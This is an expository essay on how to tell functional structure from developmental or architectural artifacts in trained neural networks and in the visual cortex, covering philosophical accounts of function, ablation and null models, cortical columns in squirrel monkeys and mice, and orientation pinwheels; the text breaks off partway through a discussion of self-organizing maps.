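# Telling functional structure from architectural artifact in trained neural networks

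## The question and the terms needed to ask it

Brains and trained neural networks contain many regularities, meaning patterns that recur inside them. Some of these patterns help the system function. Others are by-products of how the system developed or how a researcher measured it, and the system would function as well without them. Neuroscientists have argued for decades about how to tell the two kinds apart. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what goes on inside neural networks, are now having the same argument.

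In the visual cortex of cats and monkeys, many neurons fire most strongly at edges of one angle. Neighbouring neurons mostly favour similar angles, but at certain points, called pinwheels, all the angles meet like the spokes of a wheel. Language models, the networks behind chatbots, also have a regular pattern, called outlier channels. These are a handful of places in the long lists of numbers a model computes where the values are far larger than elsewhere.

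Saying that a pinwheel or an outlier channel is for something could mean two things. It could mean that the structure exists because it helps, for example that cats have pinwheels because pinwheels improved their ancestors' sight. It could also mean that the system needs the structure now, so that a cat without pinwheels would see less well. Either claim could be true without the other, and evidence for one is easy to mistake for evidence for the other.

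### The parts of a network

A neural network is made of units arranged in layers, with each layer taking its input from the one before. A unit multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. The resulting number is the unit's activation.

Current language models use a design called the transformer, which cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, a long list of numbers. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) explain in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that each layer updates a token's vector with information from that token and earlier ones, in a step called attention, and then refines it with something like an ordinary small network. In most transformers, each layer adds its result to the vector instead of overwriting it, so a running total, which researchers call the residual stream, passes through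 the whole model. An outlier channel is one coordinate of the residual stream.

Nobody writes the weights by hand. A training run begins with random starting weights, which a computer generates from a single number, the seed. The network then processes examples, and a formula called the loss scores how wrong its outputs are. For a language model the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. Calculus supplies, for every weight w, the slope of the loss L with respect to that weight, and the simplest training rule moves each weight a little way downhill:

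new w = w − η × ∂L/∂w

Here η is a small number that sets the size of the move. Each move is called a gradient step, and training consists of many of them. The optimizer is the rule that turns slopes into steps. Common optimizers are more complicated than this formula, and many rescale the step for each weight separately.

Ablation means switching off or replacing part of a trained network to see what changes. A null model is a comparison system that lacks the supposed function but keeps everything else that could produce the observed pattern. Researchers often use an untrained network with the same architecture (the same layout of layers and connections) as a null model. It has learned nothing, so learning is not needed to explain any pattern it shares with the trained network.

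### Origin and role

We can ask about a regularity's origin (why it is there) and its role (whether the system's behaviour depends on it). The answers combine in four ways.

| | Behaviour depends on it | Behaviour does not depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| **It arose because it lowered the loss** | An edge detector in an image classifier, which later layers use to recognise objects | A unit that responds to one class of image, useful early in training and idle since |
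| **It arose from the architecture, the starting weights or the optimizer** | A constant offset in one coordinate, to which later layers have adjusted | A unit's slight random preference from before training, which no later layer uses |

"Artifact" describes a regularity's origin and "functional" describes its role, so a regularity can be both. For example, the constant offset could arise because an accident of the starting weights leaves one coordinate at 50 for every token. A later unit that gives this coordinate a weight of 0.2 receives a constant 10 from it, and training adjusts the unit's other weights around that 10. Setting the coordinate to zero would lower the unit's sum by 10 on every input, which may well wreck the output. An ablation would therefore show that the network depends on the offset. But the task did not require the offset, and a network that never had it would have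 learned slightly different weights and performed just as well. To show this, researchers need a prevention experiment, in which they train a network so that the regularity cannot form and compare its performance with that of a normal one. A used by-product is a regularity like this offset, which originated as an artifact but which the finished system has come to depend on.

Class-selective neurons, which activate for one output class, are a real counterpart to the idle unit in the top row, though they may not belong there. Researchers once hoped these neurons would make image networks readable. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) recounts how later work found that they damage performance and then traced them to an early phase of training. The paper calls them a vestigial remnant and, a few lines later, a side effect of the training process. These are different claims, because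 a vestige once did something useful, as the human tailbone did when it was part of a tail, whereas a side effect need never have been useful and would belong in the bottom row. We cannot tell which description is correct by looking at the finished network.

Naomi Saphra, one of Biderman's co-authors, had made the general complaint in 2023 in *Interpretability Creationism*, an article in The Gradient. She argues that researchers find a tidy pattern in a finished model, such as attention that follows the grammar of a sentence, and supply a purpose for it without checking how it developed. She compares the results to just-so stories about how the leopard got its spots. As an easy remedy, she suggests repeating the analysis on copies of the model saved at several points during training. She does not claim that this is enough, since a causal claim still needs an intervention. Training records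 and ablations can't replace each other, because the records mainly give evidence about a pattern's origin and ablations about its role.

### Two accounts of function

Philosophers of biology arrived at this distinction by asking what separates a function from a mere effect. The heart pumps blood and also makes a throbbing sound, yet only the pumping seems to be its function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996, revised February 2026) lists what most philosophers want from an answer. It should exclude accidental usefulness (noses hold up glasses, but that is not their function) and allow for malfunction.

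Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a consequence of X's being there. The chapter *Function and Teleology* gives the example of windscreen wipers, which are on the car because they clear water. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander later explained this "because" in terms of natural selection. Their selected-effect account defines a trait's function as the past effect for which evolution favoured it. Hearts spread because they pumped blood, not because they throbbed, so their function is to pump. The account also allows for malfunction, since a trait can fail to do what it was selected to do. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) gives the example of neurons in the first visual area of the cortex, which evolution selected for detecting edges. A neuron that fires when no edge is present has failed at that function.

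Robert Cummins thought in 1975 that this answered the wrong question. In his view, a statement of function explains how a system manages to do something, whatever the history of its parts. On this causal-role account, one picks a capacity, such as delivering oxygen to the tissues, and works out what each part contributes to it. The heart contributes by pumping, and its valves and chambers each contribute to the pumping. The account applies to pistons as well as organs.

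Each account has awkward consequences. William Harvey worked out what the heart does in the seventeenth century, knowing nothing of natural selection, which is odd if selection is part of what "function" means, as the selected-effect account holds. Millikan replies that the account defines a theoretical term of modern biology and does not report what earlier speakers had in mind. New traits are a harder case. *Rethinking Biological Functions* points out that, on this account, a trait that helps bacteria survive from the moment it appears has no function until selection has worked on it for generations. The causal-role account allows a body part to have a function in producing disease. It also has no place for malfunction, since a heart with a hole in it that cannot circulate enough blood lacks the function of doing so.

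A number of philosophers, including Millikan, have concluded that biology needs both selected effects, which explain why traits are present, and causal roles, which explain what traits contribute. Using both is sensible for networks too. From here on, "functional structure" means a regularity that the system's behaviour depends on. This is close to Cummins's sense of function and similarly permissive, since even the part of a network that produces its mistakes has a causal role. Anyone who calls a structure functional therefore has to say which behaviour depends on it.

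*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) argues that the people who design, deploy or use a system choose the behaviour that defines its components' functions. If people deploy a chatbot to answer factual questions, that is its function, even if it was trained only to predict the next token, and a component's function is what it contributes to the answers. The engineers need not know that the component exists, just as Roman builders did not know about the mineral plates that help their concrete last in seawater. The proposal restores the notion of malfunction, since a chatbot that answers wrongly has failed at what its users want from it. It also implies that an ablation that barely changes the loss on ordinary text may still ruin the one task that people care about.

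### By-products and what becomes of them

In 1979 the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin attacked the habit of treating every trait as an adaptation. Their example was St Mark's Basilica in Venice. Setting a dome on rounded arches unavoidably leaves tapering triangular spaces between the arches, called spandrels. Artists filled these with mosaics that fit so well that a visitor might think the architect had designed the building around them. In biology, a spandrel is now a trait that arises as a by-product of selection for something else.

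A by-product can later become useful. In 1982, Gould and Elisabeth Vrba introduced the term "exaptation" for a trait that serves a purpose it was not originally selected for, including traits that were never selected for anything. Feathers are the usual example. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they may have spread at first through mating displays, then helped with warmth, and only later become useful for flight. In a network, a by-product that the network comes to use is an exaptation that began as a spandrel.

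Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, produced something of this sort in simulation. They used random mutation and selection to evolve small networks to detect whether certain patterns appeared on both halves of an eight-pixel "retina". In one condition, selection favoured only correct answers. In the other, it also favoured shorter total wiring. Neither condition directly rewarded modules, which are clusters of units with dense connections inside and few outside. After 25,000 generations, the median score on a standard measure of modularity was 0.42 when selection favoured shorter wiring and 0.18 when it did not. The networks selected for shorter wiring also performed better (the median one was perfect, compared with 98% correct in the other condition). When the task changed to detecting a pattern on either half, they adapted in a median of 3 generations,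 compared with 65 for the other networks.

Clune and colleagues note that such modularity makes networks quicker to adapt, so later selection could build on it even if it arose as a spandrel. Its origin is clear enough here because the experimenters controlled it, but its role is less clear because the more modular networks also had fewer units and connections. Clune and colleagues allow that having fewer values to tune may account for some of the better performance.

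### What gradient descent can select

Those networks evolved, but gradient descent sets the weights of most networks today through repeated gradient steps. Goldstein and Levinstein apply the selected-effect account directly to these networks. In their view, the function of a weight pattern is its role in lowering the loss during training, because training retains configurations that reduce error much as evolution retains traits that raise fitness.

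We can adapt this by counting a weight pattern as selected if its effect on the loss is part of why training built or kept it. Under the simple rule above, a weight's final value is its starting value minus η times the sum of the slopes at every step. If that sum is large, the weight has its final value because of its effect on the loss. A weight whose slope was zero at every step keeps its starting value, so it was not selected.

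Many training runs also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. At a rate of one part in 100,000 per step, a weight whose loss gradient is zero falls to about 37% of its starting size after 100,000 steps. A weight's survival is therefore some evidence of selection in a run with decay, but hardly any in a run without it.

Training can also keep a regularity it did not build. It did not build the offset of 50 described earlier, but once later units have adjusted to that offset, moving away from 50 raises the loss, and training pushes the coordinate back. Biologists have the same difficulty with feathers, and Peter Godfrey-Smith's answer was to define a trait's function by recent selection, whatever first produced the trait. For networks, it seems better to record both whether training built a regularity and whether training kept it, because these facts predict different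 things. A regularity that training only kept may never appear under another optimizer, and the network may work just as well without it.

Training computes a slope of the loss for each weight, but never for a property such as "having an outlier channel". Thousands of weights may each have moved because the move lowered the loss, while a pattern across them arose as a by-product, as a heart's throbbing is a by-product of its pumping. To say that training selected the pattern, one must show that the pattern itself made a difference to the loss. The slopes at the end of training don't help, because at a minimum of the loss they are zero for every weight, whether or not the network depends on it.

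Training resembles evolution only up to a point. Evolution works on a population whose members vary at random, and a trait spreads because its bearers leave more offspring. A training run changes a single network, which has no offspring, through steps calculated to reduce the loss. Goldstein and Levinstein mention the lack of randomness but judge it irrelevant, because both processes make sense of the idea of a goal and of normal and abnormal pursuit of it. That may be right for their question, which is whether a network's states can represent the world. The lack of a population matters more for telling function from artifact. A biologist can sometimes compare animals that have a trait with animals that lack it, but an ordinary training run provides no network without the pattern to compare against, so researchers have to make one.

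*Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) treats the random starting weights as a substitute for the population, with gradient descent amplifying the useful patterns among them. Nothing adds new variation after that, so this would be selection from a fixed stock. Justin Garson's notion of "differential retention" is perhaps a closer fit. On his account, a part can gain a function because the body retained it within one lifetime.

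Kaznatcheev and Kording (2022), in *Nothing makes sense in deep learning, except in the light of evolution*, place selection in the research field rather than in training. They treat training as development, like the growth of an embryo, and the field as the place where algorithms evolve: they vary, inherit traits from earlier papers, and spread or vanish. If they are right, a pattern that the architecture forces on every network could still have a selected function, because researchers may have kept the architecture for what the pattern does, which no record of a single training run would show.

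### Where artifacts come from

A network's architecture can impose a pattern regardless of the task. Convolutional networks, a common design for images, apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image, so an edge detector in one corner is also present everywhere else.

Starting weights account for much of what differs between runs. The units within an ordinary layer are interchangeable at the outset, since swapping two of them along with their connections leaves the output unchanged. The seed therefore largely determines which unit becomes the edge detector. The detector may be functional even though its position in the layer is an artifact. Biderman and colleagues give this kind of reason for thinking that a claim like "neuron 347 in layer 8 detects indirect objects" is made at the wrong level.

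The choice of optimizer can affect the trained weights because different optimizers take different paths, even when they start from the same weights and reach the same loss. An optimizer that rescales the step for each weight separately can single out individual coordinates that the architecture treats like any others. This is a suspected cause of outlier channels.

Sometimes the pattern comes from the method of analysis and tells us little about the system. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who discovered that neurons in the visual cortex respond to edges at particular angles, recorded from anaesthetised cats. *The life of the cortical column* (Haueis, 2016) recounts that they had to rule out the drug as the cause of the responses, and could do so because Hubel had earlier recorded from awake cats. Interpretability researchers have a similar worry about sparse autoencoders, small networks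 that rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a long learned list. People find many of these directions easy to name. But *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that autoencoders get similar interpretability scores on trained transformers and on ones with random weights, so a good score cannot by itself show that a network learned anything.

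Regularities that a network inherits from its training data are distinct from artifacts of the architecture, the seed, the optimizer or the method. Saphra gives the example of language models in which words that are close in the grammar of a sentence also have similar vectors. This similarity could arise without the model working out the grammar, simply because some words, such as "football" and "match", often occur together, while others, such as "uncle" and "football", seldom do. The pattern was already in the text, and the network may or may not use it. Some structure in the input even survives a pass through random weights, since two nearly identical photographs generally produce nearly identical activations in an untrained network. When a trained and an untrained network show the same pattern, the cause could therefore be the architecture they share or the data both received. Separating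 these takes another comparison, such as giving the same untrained network scrambled inputs.

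## Comparing species and individuals: do cortical columns have a function?

Neuroscientists can rarely stop a brain structure from forming without changing anything else, but they can look for animals that grew up without it. If these animals see as well as animals that have the structure, sight probably does not depend on it. The best-known argument of this kind concerns cortical columns, which are groups of neurons that run vertically through the layers of the cortex and respond to similar stimuli.

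### How the column became a building block

In the mid-1950s Vernon Mountcastle recorded from single neurons in the part of the cat's cortex that handles touch. When he lowered an electrode straight down from the surface, most of the cells along its path responded to the same kind of stimulation, such as a bent hair or the rotation of a joint, and to the same spot on the body. When he inserted the electrode at 45 degrees, the spot shifted gradually. Mountcastle concluded that cells with similar responses are arranged in vertical columns, each at most half a millimetre wide.

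The idea met so much scepticism that, as Haueis recounts, Mountcastle's co-workers asked not to be named as authors on the paper. Anatomists thought of the cortex as a stack of horizontal layers, which were clearly visible in stained slices, while columns were not. When Mountcastle and the anatomist Tom Powell repeated the recordings in macaques, the responses changed about every half a millimetre, but the tissue had no visible border at those points. Some of Mountcastle's indirect support came from cats that could still make visual discriminations after vertical cuts in the cortex, which suggested that the cortex could work without intact horizontal connections.

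Hubel and Wiesel extended the idea of the column to the visual cortex and proposed a function for it. They distinguished simple cells, which respond to an edge at one angle in one place, from complex cells, which respond to that angle anywhere within a wider area. They supposed that each complex cell receives input from several simple cells. A column of cells that prefer the same angle would then group together the cells that need to connect, and in 1962 they tentatively called it "a functional unit of cortex". They had no direct evidence of these connections, which were plausible because they would explain the recordings.

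Hubel and Wiesel later found a different kind of column in monkeys. Signals from the eyes reach the cortex through a relay station in the thalamus, which keeps the two eyes' signals in separate layers. They damaged one of these layers and stained the dying nerve endings in the cortex. The endings formed stripes called ocular dominance columns, each a quarter to half a millimetre wide and separated by gaps that belonged to the other eye.

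The orientation columns were less tidy. In one long recording, Hubel and Wiesel counted 22 shifts of preferred angle where the tissue contained 32 vertical rows of cells. They conceded in 1974 that one must either broaden the definition of a column or decide the orientation system is not strictly columnar. But by then physiologists were finding columns in many sensory areas and some higher ones, and Mountcastle's phrase "elementary unit of organization" was eventually applied to columns throughout the cortex. *Columnar connectome* defends columns as the cortex's modular units, and *From Brain Lobes to Neurons*, a 2025 paper about a 3D video of the brain, still calls the column the cortex's "basic functional unit".

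### Horton and Adams's objections

Jonathan Horton and Daniel Adams marked the column's fiftieth anniversary in 2005 with a review titled *The cortical column: a structure without a function*. One of their complaints was about terminology. A minicolumn is a thin vertical band of cells a few hundredths of a millimetre across. Mountcastle's columns are roughly ten times as wide, and a hypercolumn contains a complete set of columns, for example one for every edge angle. According to Thinking as a Hobby (2008), a blog that summarised the review, Horton and Adams accepted "hypercolumn" but found the other terms loosely used. This matters because we can learn little about one of these structures from evidence about another. For instance, finding that minicolumns exist everywhere would not show that ocular dominance stripes have a function.

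Their next objection was the lack of borders, a problem Powell and Mountcastle had also run into. Haueis and Margulies (2026) trace the history of this objection in *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience*. Mountcastle had answered that minicolumns are separate units because their vertical connections are stronger than their horizontal ones. Better tracing methods later provided evidence against this by showing that 90% of synapses connect to neurons more than a tenth of a millimetre outside the minicolumn. Many cortical areas are also not columnar. The primary auditory cortex, for example, has several maps of response properties, but they often occupy only some of the layers. These findings are strong evidence against the column as a discrete unit that recurs throughout the cortex. They are weaker evidence against columns having a role where they do occur, since a group of cells can perform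 a function without having a clear border.

Comparisons between species help test whether cortical columns have a function. Rats and squirrels have neurons sharply tuned to edge angle but no orientation columns. Their cells have a salt-and-pepper arrangement, in which neighbours prefer unrelated angles. Cats, raccoons and beavers have whiskers but lack barrels, the clusters of cortical cells that each serve one whisker in rats and mice. Guinea pigs have barrels but do not sweep their whiskers back and forth as rats do. Some primates have ocular dominance columns and others do not, yet the two groups have similar visual abilities.

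Rats have sharply tuned cells without columns, which shows that sharp tuning does not require columns, but columns may still have a function in cats. Similarly, the guinea pig's barrels rule out only the idea that barrels are for whisking, since barrels may still help with touch from whiskers at rest. Rats and cats also differ in brain size, visual acuity and much else, and any of these differences could hide a benefit of columns. Comparing members of one species removes most of these differences, which is why Horton and Adams put so much weight on the squirrel monkey.

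### Squirrel monkeys with and without columns

In macaques, ocular dominance columns form regular stripes about 0.4 millimetres wide. *Development of ocular dominance columns across rodents and other species* notes that researchers at first presumed the columns were linked to stereoscopic vision, the perception of depth from small differences between the two eyes' images. One common way to see the stripes is to disable one eye and later stain slices of the primary visual cortex (V1) for cytochrome oxidase, an enzyme whose level falls where neurons have been inactive. The disabled eye's stripes come out pale.

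Adams and Horton compared individual squirrel monkeys in a 2003 paper. Some had columns like a macaque's and others had none. In one monkey, part of V1 had clear columns and the rest had none. According to Haueis and Margulies, 30% of the squirrel monkeys examined lack the columns, and animals with columns in only part of V1 had intact vision.

Each part of V1 handles its own part of the visual field, so one could compare the partly striped monkey's depth vision in the areas served by columns with its depth vision elsewhere. Genes and upbringing would be the same for both. But when squirrel monkeys have columns, these tend to lie in the region for peripheral vision, where sight is poorer anyway. A fair test would also need monkeys without columns, to show how much depth vision normally declines towards the edge of the visual field.

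Adams and Horton (2006), in *Monocular Cells Without Ocular Dominance Columns*, looked for differences in the neurons themselves. They recorded from single cells in nine squirrel monkeys and then labelled the columns in each brain. They found that the species has many cells in layer 4, where signals from the thalamus mainly arrive, that respond to only one eye. As the title indicates, such cells can exist without columns. A cell's preference for one eye is therefore separate from the grouping of such cells into stripes, and a brain could depend on the cells without depending on the stripes.

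In the most recent examination, *The Expression Patterns of Cytochrome Oxidase and Immediate-Early Genes*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2021) used a more sensitive method to study five squirrel monkeys. They removed one eye from three and injected a nerve toxin into one eye of the other two. Besides staining for the enzyme, they measured the products of two genes that neurons switch on when they fire. Four of the monkeys spent a night in the dark and then an hour or two in the light, so that the genes would respond strongly to what the working eye saw. Layer 4 was uniform in all five monkeys. The same method had revealed columns in owl monkeys and even patches in rats, so the absence of columns here is more convincing than a negative result from the older stain.

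The result is still surprising, because if 30% of squirrel monkeys lack columns, the chance that five unrelated ones all do is 0.3⁵, or about 1 in 400. Li and colleagues suggest that their animals may have been related. Two of the five are weaker cases, because the toxin left no visible change in the thalamus and may not have fully silenced the eye. For the other three alone, the chance is still below 3%. Either the columns run in families or the 30% figure does not hold for every population of squirrel monkeys.

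None of this work tested the monkeys' depth vision. The claim that squirrel monkeys see depth without columns rests largely on a 1995 study by Margaret Livingstone and colleagues, who recorded electrical responses to random-dot patterns whose depth is visible only by combining the input from both eyes. The responses matched the depth in the patterns. But as Li and colleagues point out, the study used a single monkey, and nobody examined its brain for columns. If 70% of squirrel monkeys have at least some columns, this one probably did too. There is also good evidence that the species' visual acuity equals that of humans, but people didn't think the columns were for acuity.

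### A by-product of how synapses form

Dale Purves and colleagues questioned the purpose of columns in 1992, well before anyone knew how much individual squirrel monkeys vary. They argued that the brain's functions do not require columnar patterns. *Möbius-strip-like columnar functional connections are revealed in somato-sensory receptive field centroids* quotes their alternative explanation, that the patterns arise "as an incidental consequence of the rules of synapse formation". For instance, if nerve endings that fire together tend to settle on the same cells, each eye's endings would gather into patches whether or not the patches are useful, because endings from the same eye fire together more often than endings from different eyes.

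Livingstone found large, clear columns in a squirrel monkey with a squint, whose eyes would have sent less similar signals than usual. Such a rule predicts this, but one animal is weak evidence in a species this variable. The variation also fits such a rule. *A simpler primate brain*, a review of the marmoset visual system, suggests that the separation of the two eyes' inputs in some adult primates may be left over from a partly random developmental process.

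Purves and colleagues made a claim about how cortical columns originate. Even if they were right, columns could be a by-product that the brain uses, so the case that columns have no function still rests on the comparisons between animals.

### What the comparisons may have missed

Researchers can easily conclude that an animal has no deficit when they haven't tested for the right one, as Hubel and Wiesel nearly did in the 1960s. They cut an eye muscle in newborn kittens to give them a squint. The kittens' visual performance later seemed so normal that they almost abandoned the project. When they recorded from the cortex, nearly all the cells responded mainly to one eye, whereas in a normal cat most respond to both. A test of stereoscopic vision, which requires comparing input from the two eyes, would probably have exposed the change. Squirrel monkeys may likewise have a deficit that ordinary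 behaviour does not reveal.

Alternatively, animals without columns may do the same job in another way. Li and colleagues suggest that squirrel monkeys might judge depth by combining the angle between their eyes with how well the two images match. If so, columns could be essential to stereoscopic vision in macaques but unnecessary in squirrel monkeys. This would explain the difference between species, but it is less convincing for differences between individuals, because monkeys of one species would have to develop different mechanisms depending on whether columns happened to form. Anyone who uses this argument to defend the claim that columns have a function should be able to identify the alternative mechanism, which so far is only a suggestion.

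Columns might also have a benefit that vision tests would not detect. Several theorists think that grouping cells which need to connect keeps the wiring short and so saves space, a principle Hubel and Wiesel also appealed to. On this view, an animal without columns would see perfectly well but need more wiring. Li and colleagues mention a version in which preferences for angle, colour and eye compete for space, and distinct eye stripes appear only when space is tight. Squirrel monkeys may have enough space, or weaker preferences for angle or colour. Li and colleagues recommend mapping those preferences in squirrel monkeys, which could test this idea.

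The age at which animals are compared also matters. Early work on marmosets suggested that they have ocular dominance columns when young and lose them as adults. If columns help to guide connections during growth, an adult without them may already have benefited from them.

But those adult marmosets may not have lost their columns. One study found columns in two of four normal adults, and several attempts with optical imaging found none. *Monocular inhibition reveals temporal and spatial changes in gene expression* then used the gene method on 11 adults and saw clear columns in every one. Before this, the marmoset would have served as evidence that a primate can do without columns. Any comparison between animals with and without columns therefore depends on whether the method used could have detected columns in the animals said to lack them.

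### Columns in mice

Rodents were the largest group thought to lack ocular dominance columns. In *A column-like organization for ocular dominance in mouse visual cortex*, Goltstein, Laubender and colleagues (2025) found that the mouse's visual cortex does have a map for eye preference. Most researchers had believed it did not, and some models explained why a cortex that small could not have one.

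The researchers used nine mice with a gene that makes active neurons glow, and filmed about a square millimetre of cortex through a window in the skull. The lightly anaesthetised mice watched moving gratings while shutters covered one eye or the other. An average of 5,804 layer 4 neurons per mouse responded to the gratings, of which 4,435 preferred the eye on the opposite side of the head and 1,369 preferred the eye on the same side. The cells that preferred the same-side eye formed clusters about 0.16 millimetres across. Each mouse had an average of 2.7 visible clusters, though only about half of the relevant region was in view. The researchers then imaged 37 levels, from layer 2/3 down to the top of layer 5, and found that the clusters continued above and below layer 4, as a column would.

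Random scatter also produces clumps, so Goltstein and colleagues compared the clusters with several null models. In one, they shuffled the eye preferences among all the neurons. This destroyed the clusters, but also the boundary between the part of V1 that serves both eyes and the part that serves one, which alone might have produced the effect. So they also swapped preferences only between neurons a short distance apart, which scrambles the fine pattern but keeps the boundary. The real clusters still stood out. They also appeared with different analysis software and in a second strain of mice.

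These clusters differ from the stripes in a macaque. Goltstein and colleagues scored each cell from −1 (responds only to the same-side eye) to +1 (responds only to the opposite eye). The average was 0.31 across all cells and −0.07 near the centre of a cluster. The two eyes are therefore about equally strong there, whereas the opposite eye dominates elsewhere in this cortex. A cluster could serve to combine signals from the two eyes rather than keep them apart. The clusters are also round or irregular, and they have no clear relation to the cortex's map of the visual field, whereas eye preference and that map are closely linked in cats and monkeys. Goltstein and colleagues found no orientation map, and they consider it too early to say whether the clusters and the stripes are fundamentally the same structure.

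The claim that rodents lack columns no longer holds for eye preference, especially since other groups had already found similar patches in rats, but it still holds for edge angle. The finding also weakens the argument from species. Mice have neurons sensitive to small differences between the two eyes' images and use these differences to judge distance, so if they had lacked columns, they would have been a clear example of binocular depth vision without them.

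This is not evidence that the columns help. Species as distant as mice and monkeys could share a pattern because their synapses form by the same rules, as Purves and colleagues would expect. Goltstein and colleagues themselves note that the columns now seem widespread, yet little can be said about what they are for.

### Retiring the building block

Horton and Adams's review dealt with both whether columns have a function and whether the column is the building block of the cortex, but these are separate questions. Haueis and Margulies address the second, arguing that a field should retire a concept that persistently fails to serve its central goal, even after methods improve. The central goal of "cortical column" was to identify a building block, meaning an anatomically discrete module that performs the same computation everywhere in the cortex. The missing borders, the non-columnar areas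 and the variation between animals remain obstacles to that goal after seven decades of research, so Haueis and Margulies conclude that the concept should be retired.

They accept that columns exist. The word may cover several kinds of structure, some more important than others, and columns remain useful for studying how such structures evolve and for validating new imaging techniques. Ocular dominance columns could turn out to be vital to macaques even if they are not a building block of the cortex.

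Replacing a concept makes sense only if its goal is still worth pursuing and the new concept avoids the old one's problems. Horton and Adams would retire the concept of the column without replacing it, because they think each cortical area needs its own painstaking description. da Costa and Martin (2010) keep the goal and propose the canonical microcircuit, a standard pattern of connections between types of neuron. In the version based on recordings from the cat's V1, cells in layer 4 receive a weak signal from the thalamus and pass it to layers 2 and 3. Layers 2 and 3 exchange signals with layer 5, which sends output to layer 6 and to regions below the cortex.

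The circuit has no fixed width, so it does not need borders, and its cells need not share a preference, so areas without columns are not evidence against it. Researchers have compared cats, macaques and rodents to some extent, but it is still unknown whether the circuit is the same in all mammals. Variation between species was evidence against the column, and it could also turn out to be evidence against the circuit proposed to replace it.

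### How much a missing deficit proves

Goltstein and colleagues doubt that anyone could remove columns from a cortex without massively disturbing its circuits. *Strategies for assembling columns and layers in the Drosophila visual system* describes the same problem with genetic experiments, since mutations that disrupt columns often damage other wiring as well. Natural variation is therefore the most practical way to test whether columns have a function. If animals with and without columns perform equally well, that is evidence against a function, and it is stronger the more likely the experiment was to detect a difference.

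Suppose that columns improve a monkey's depth vision by one standard deviation, a common measure of how much individuals differ. An experiment with five monkeys of each kind, judged at the usual 5% significance level, would detect this improvement only about 29% of the time. Bayes' rule says how far a result of "no difference" should then change our minds:

odds of a function afterwards = odds before × (1 − chance of detecting it) / (1 − 0.05)

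Someone who started at 50% would drop only to about 43%. With 17 monkeys of each kind, the chance of detection rises to about 80%, and the same result would lower their estimate to about 17%. But if only 30% of squirrel monkeys lack columns, finding 17 without them would take nearly 60 animals. Detecting an improvement half as large would require 64 of each kind. The actual evidence on depth vision falls far short of this, since it comes from one monkey whose brain nobody examined.

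Researchers have mapped the columns in squirrel monkeys only by injecting or disabling an eye and later examining slices of the brain, so they would have to finish any behavioural tests before they knew which animals had columns. In other species, imaging can show the columns in a living brain. *Decoding of columnar-level organization across cortical depth using BOLD- and CBV-fMRI*, for example, maps them in individual people, who could also take tests of depth vision. Goltstein and colleagues propose a similar study in mice, whose clusters are visibly stronger in some animals than in others. If the clusters contribute to depth perception, mice with stronger clusters should on average be better at judging distance with both eyes.

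## Theories of map formation: are pinwheels by-products?

Comparing animals can show whether a species manages without a structure, but it is a poor way to learn why the structure forms. Neuroscientists study that question with models. They specify rules for how neurons connect or change their preferences, simulate them until a pattern appears, and check which rules are necessary to produce it. Much of this work concerns orientation maps, the layout of preferred edge angles across V1, the primary visual cortex.

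### Maps in cats, salt and pepper in rats

Optical imaging, which detects changes in the light that active tissue reflects, shows the layout of a cat's V1 from above. Most of the surface consists of iso-orientation domains, patches whose neurons prefer nearly the same angle. The domains meet at pinwheel centres, and a small circle around a centre passes through every preferred angle from 0 to 180 degrees once.

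In 2005 Kenichi Ohki and colleagues imaged individual neurons in cats and rats. The cats' pinwheels were orderly down to single cells, while the rats had the salt-and-pepper arrangement. Together, the sharply tuned rat neurons still covered every angle, and the rats' V1 had an orderly map of the visual field, so rats can presumably tell angles apart without an orientation map.

Jung, Almasi and colleagues (2022) report in *Orientation pinwheels in primary visual cortex of a highly visual marsupial* that cats, ferrets, sheep, tree shrews and primates have pinwheels, while mice, rats, squirrels, rabbits and the agouti, a large rodent, do not. The grey squirrel is evidence against the view that good eyesight requires a map, since it has sharp vision and a V1 about as large as that of some animals with pinwheels.

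Ibbotson and Jung (2020), in *Origins of Functional Organization in the Visual Cortex*, looked for traits that separate species with pinwheels from species without them. The best predictor they found was the density of ganglion cells, which carry the eye's output to the brain, at the centre of the retina relative to its edge. Species with a ratio below 4 lack pinwheels and species with a ratio above 7 have them. The wallaby, with a ratio of 20, was later found to have them too. Other traits were worse predictors. Hunting doesn't separate the groups, because primates have pinwheels though most eat fruit, and one carnivorous rodent has a salt-and-pepper layout. Forward-facing eyes don't either, because ferrets and tree shrews have pinwheels and eyes set well to the side. The number of neurons in V1 is a better predictor than these two, but the agouti has 12 million and no map, while the ferret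 has 7.6 million and a map.

This correlation may mean that maps result from how densely the eye samples the scene. SUNY Optometry's *How brains form visual maps* describes one such theory, in which denser sampling brings more inputs per point of the visual field and a larger cortex to hold them. But every species known to lack a map is a rodent or a rabbit, so the lack of maps could equally be a trait of that one lineage.

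Coverage and continuity are conflicting demands on any layout of preferences. Coverage means that every angle has neurons at every point of the visual field, so that the animal is not blind to, say, vertical edges in one spot. Continuity means that neighbouring neurons prefer similar angles. A salt-and-pepper layout has coverage without continuity, while a pinwheel map gives up some of each. Coverage has an obvious use, but it is less clear what continuity adds. Wilson and Bednar (2015), in *What, if anything, are topological maps for?*, look for an answer in four families of theory.

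### Learning that spreads to neighbours

Teuvo Kohonen's self-organizing map, an algorithm from 1982, starts with a flat sheet of model neurons. Each has a list of weights, one for every input, and responds most strongly to an input that resembles its weights. For each training image, the algorithm takes two steps. It finds the neuron whose weights best match the image, and then it moves the weights of that neuron and its neighbours a little closer to the image:

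new w = w + ε × h(d) × (x − w)

Here x is the image, ε is a small learning rate, and d is a neuron's distance on the sheet from the best-matching one. The neighbourhood function h is 1 at d = 0 and falls towards 0 as d grows. Over many images, the weights spread out to cover what the images contain, and neighbouring neurons become similar because their weights are updated together. Trained on oriented edges, the sheet develops pinwheels. In versions closer to biology, interactions between neurons replace the explicit search for the best match. Each neuron excites those close to it and inhibits those further away, so that a patch of activity comes to dominate.

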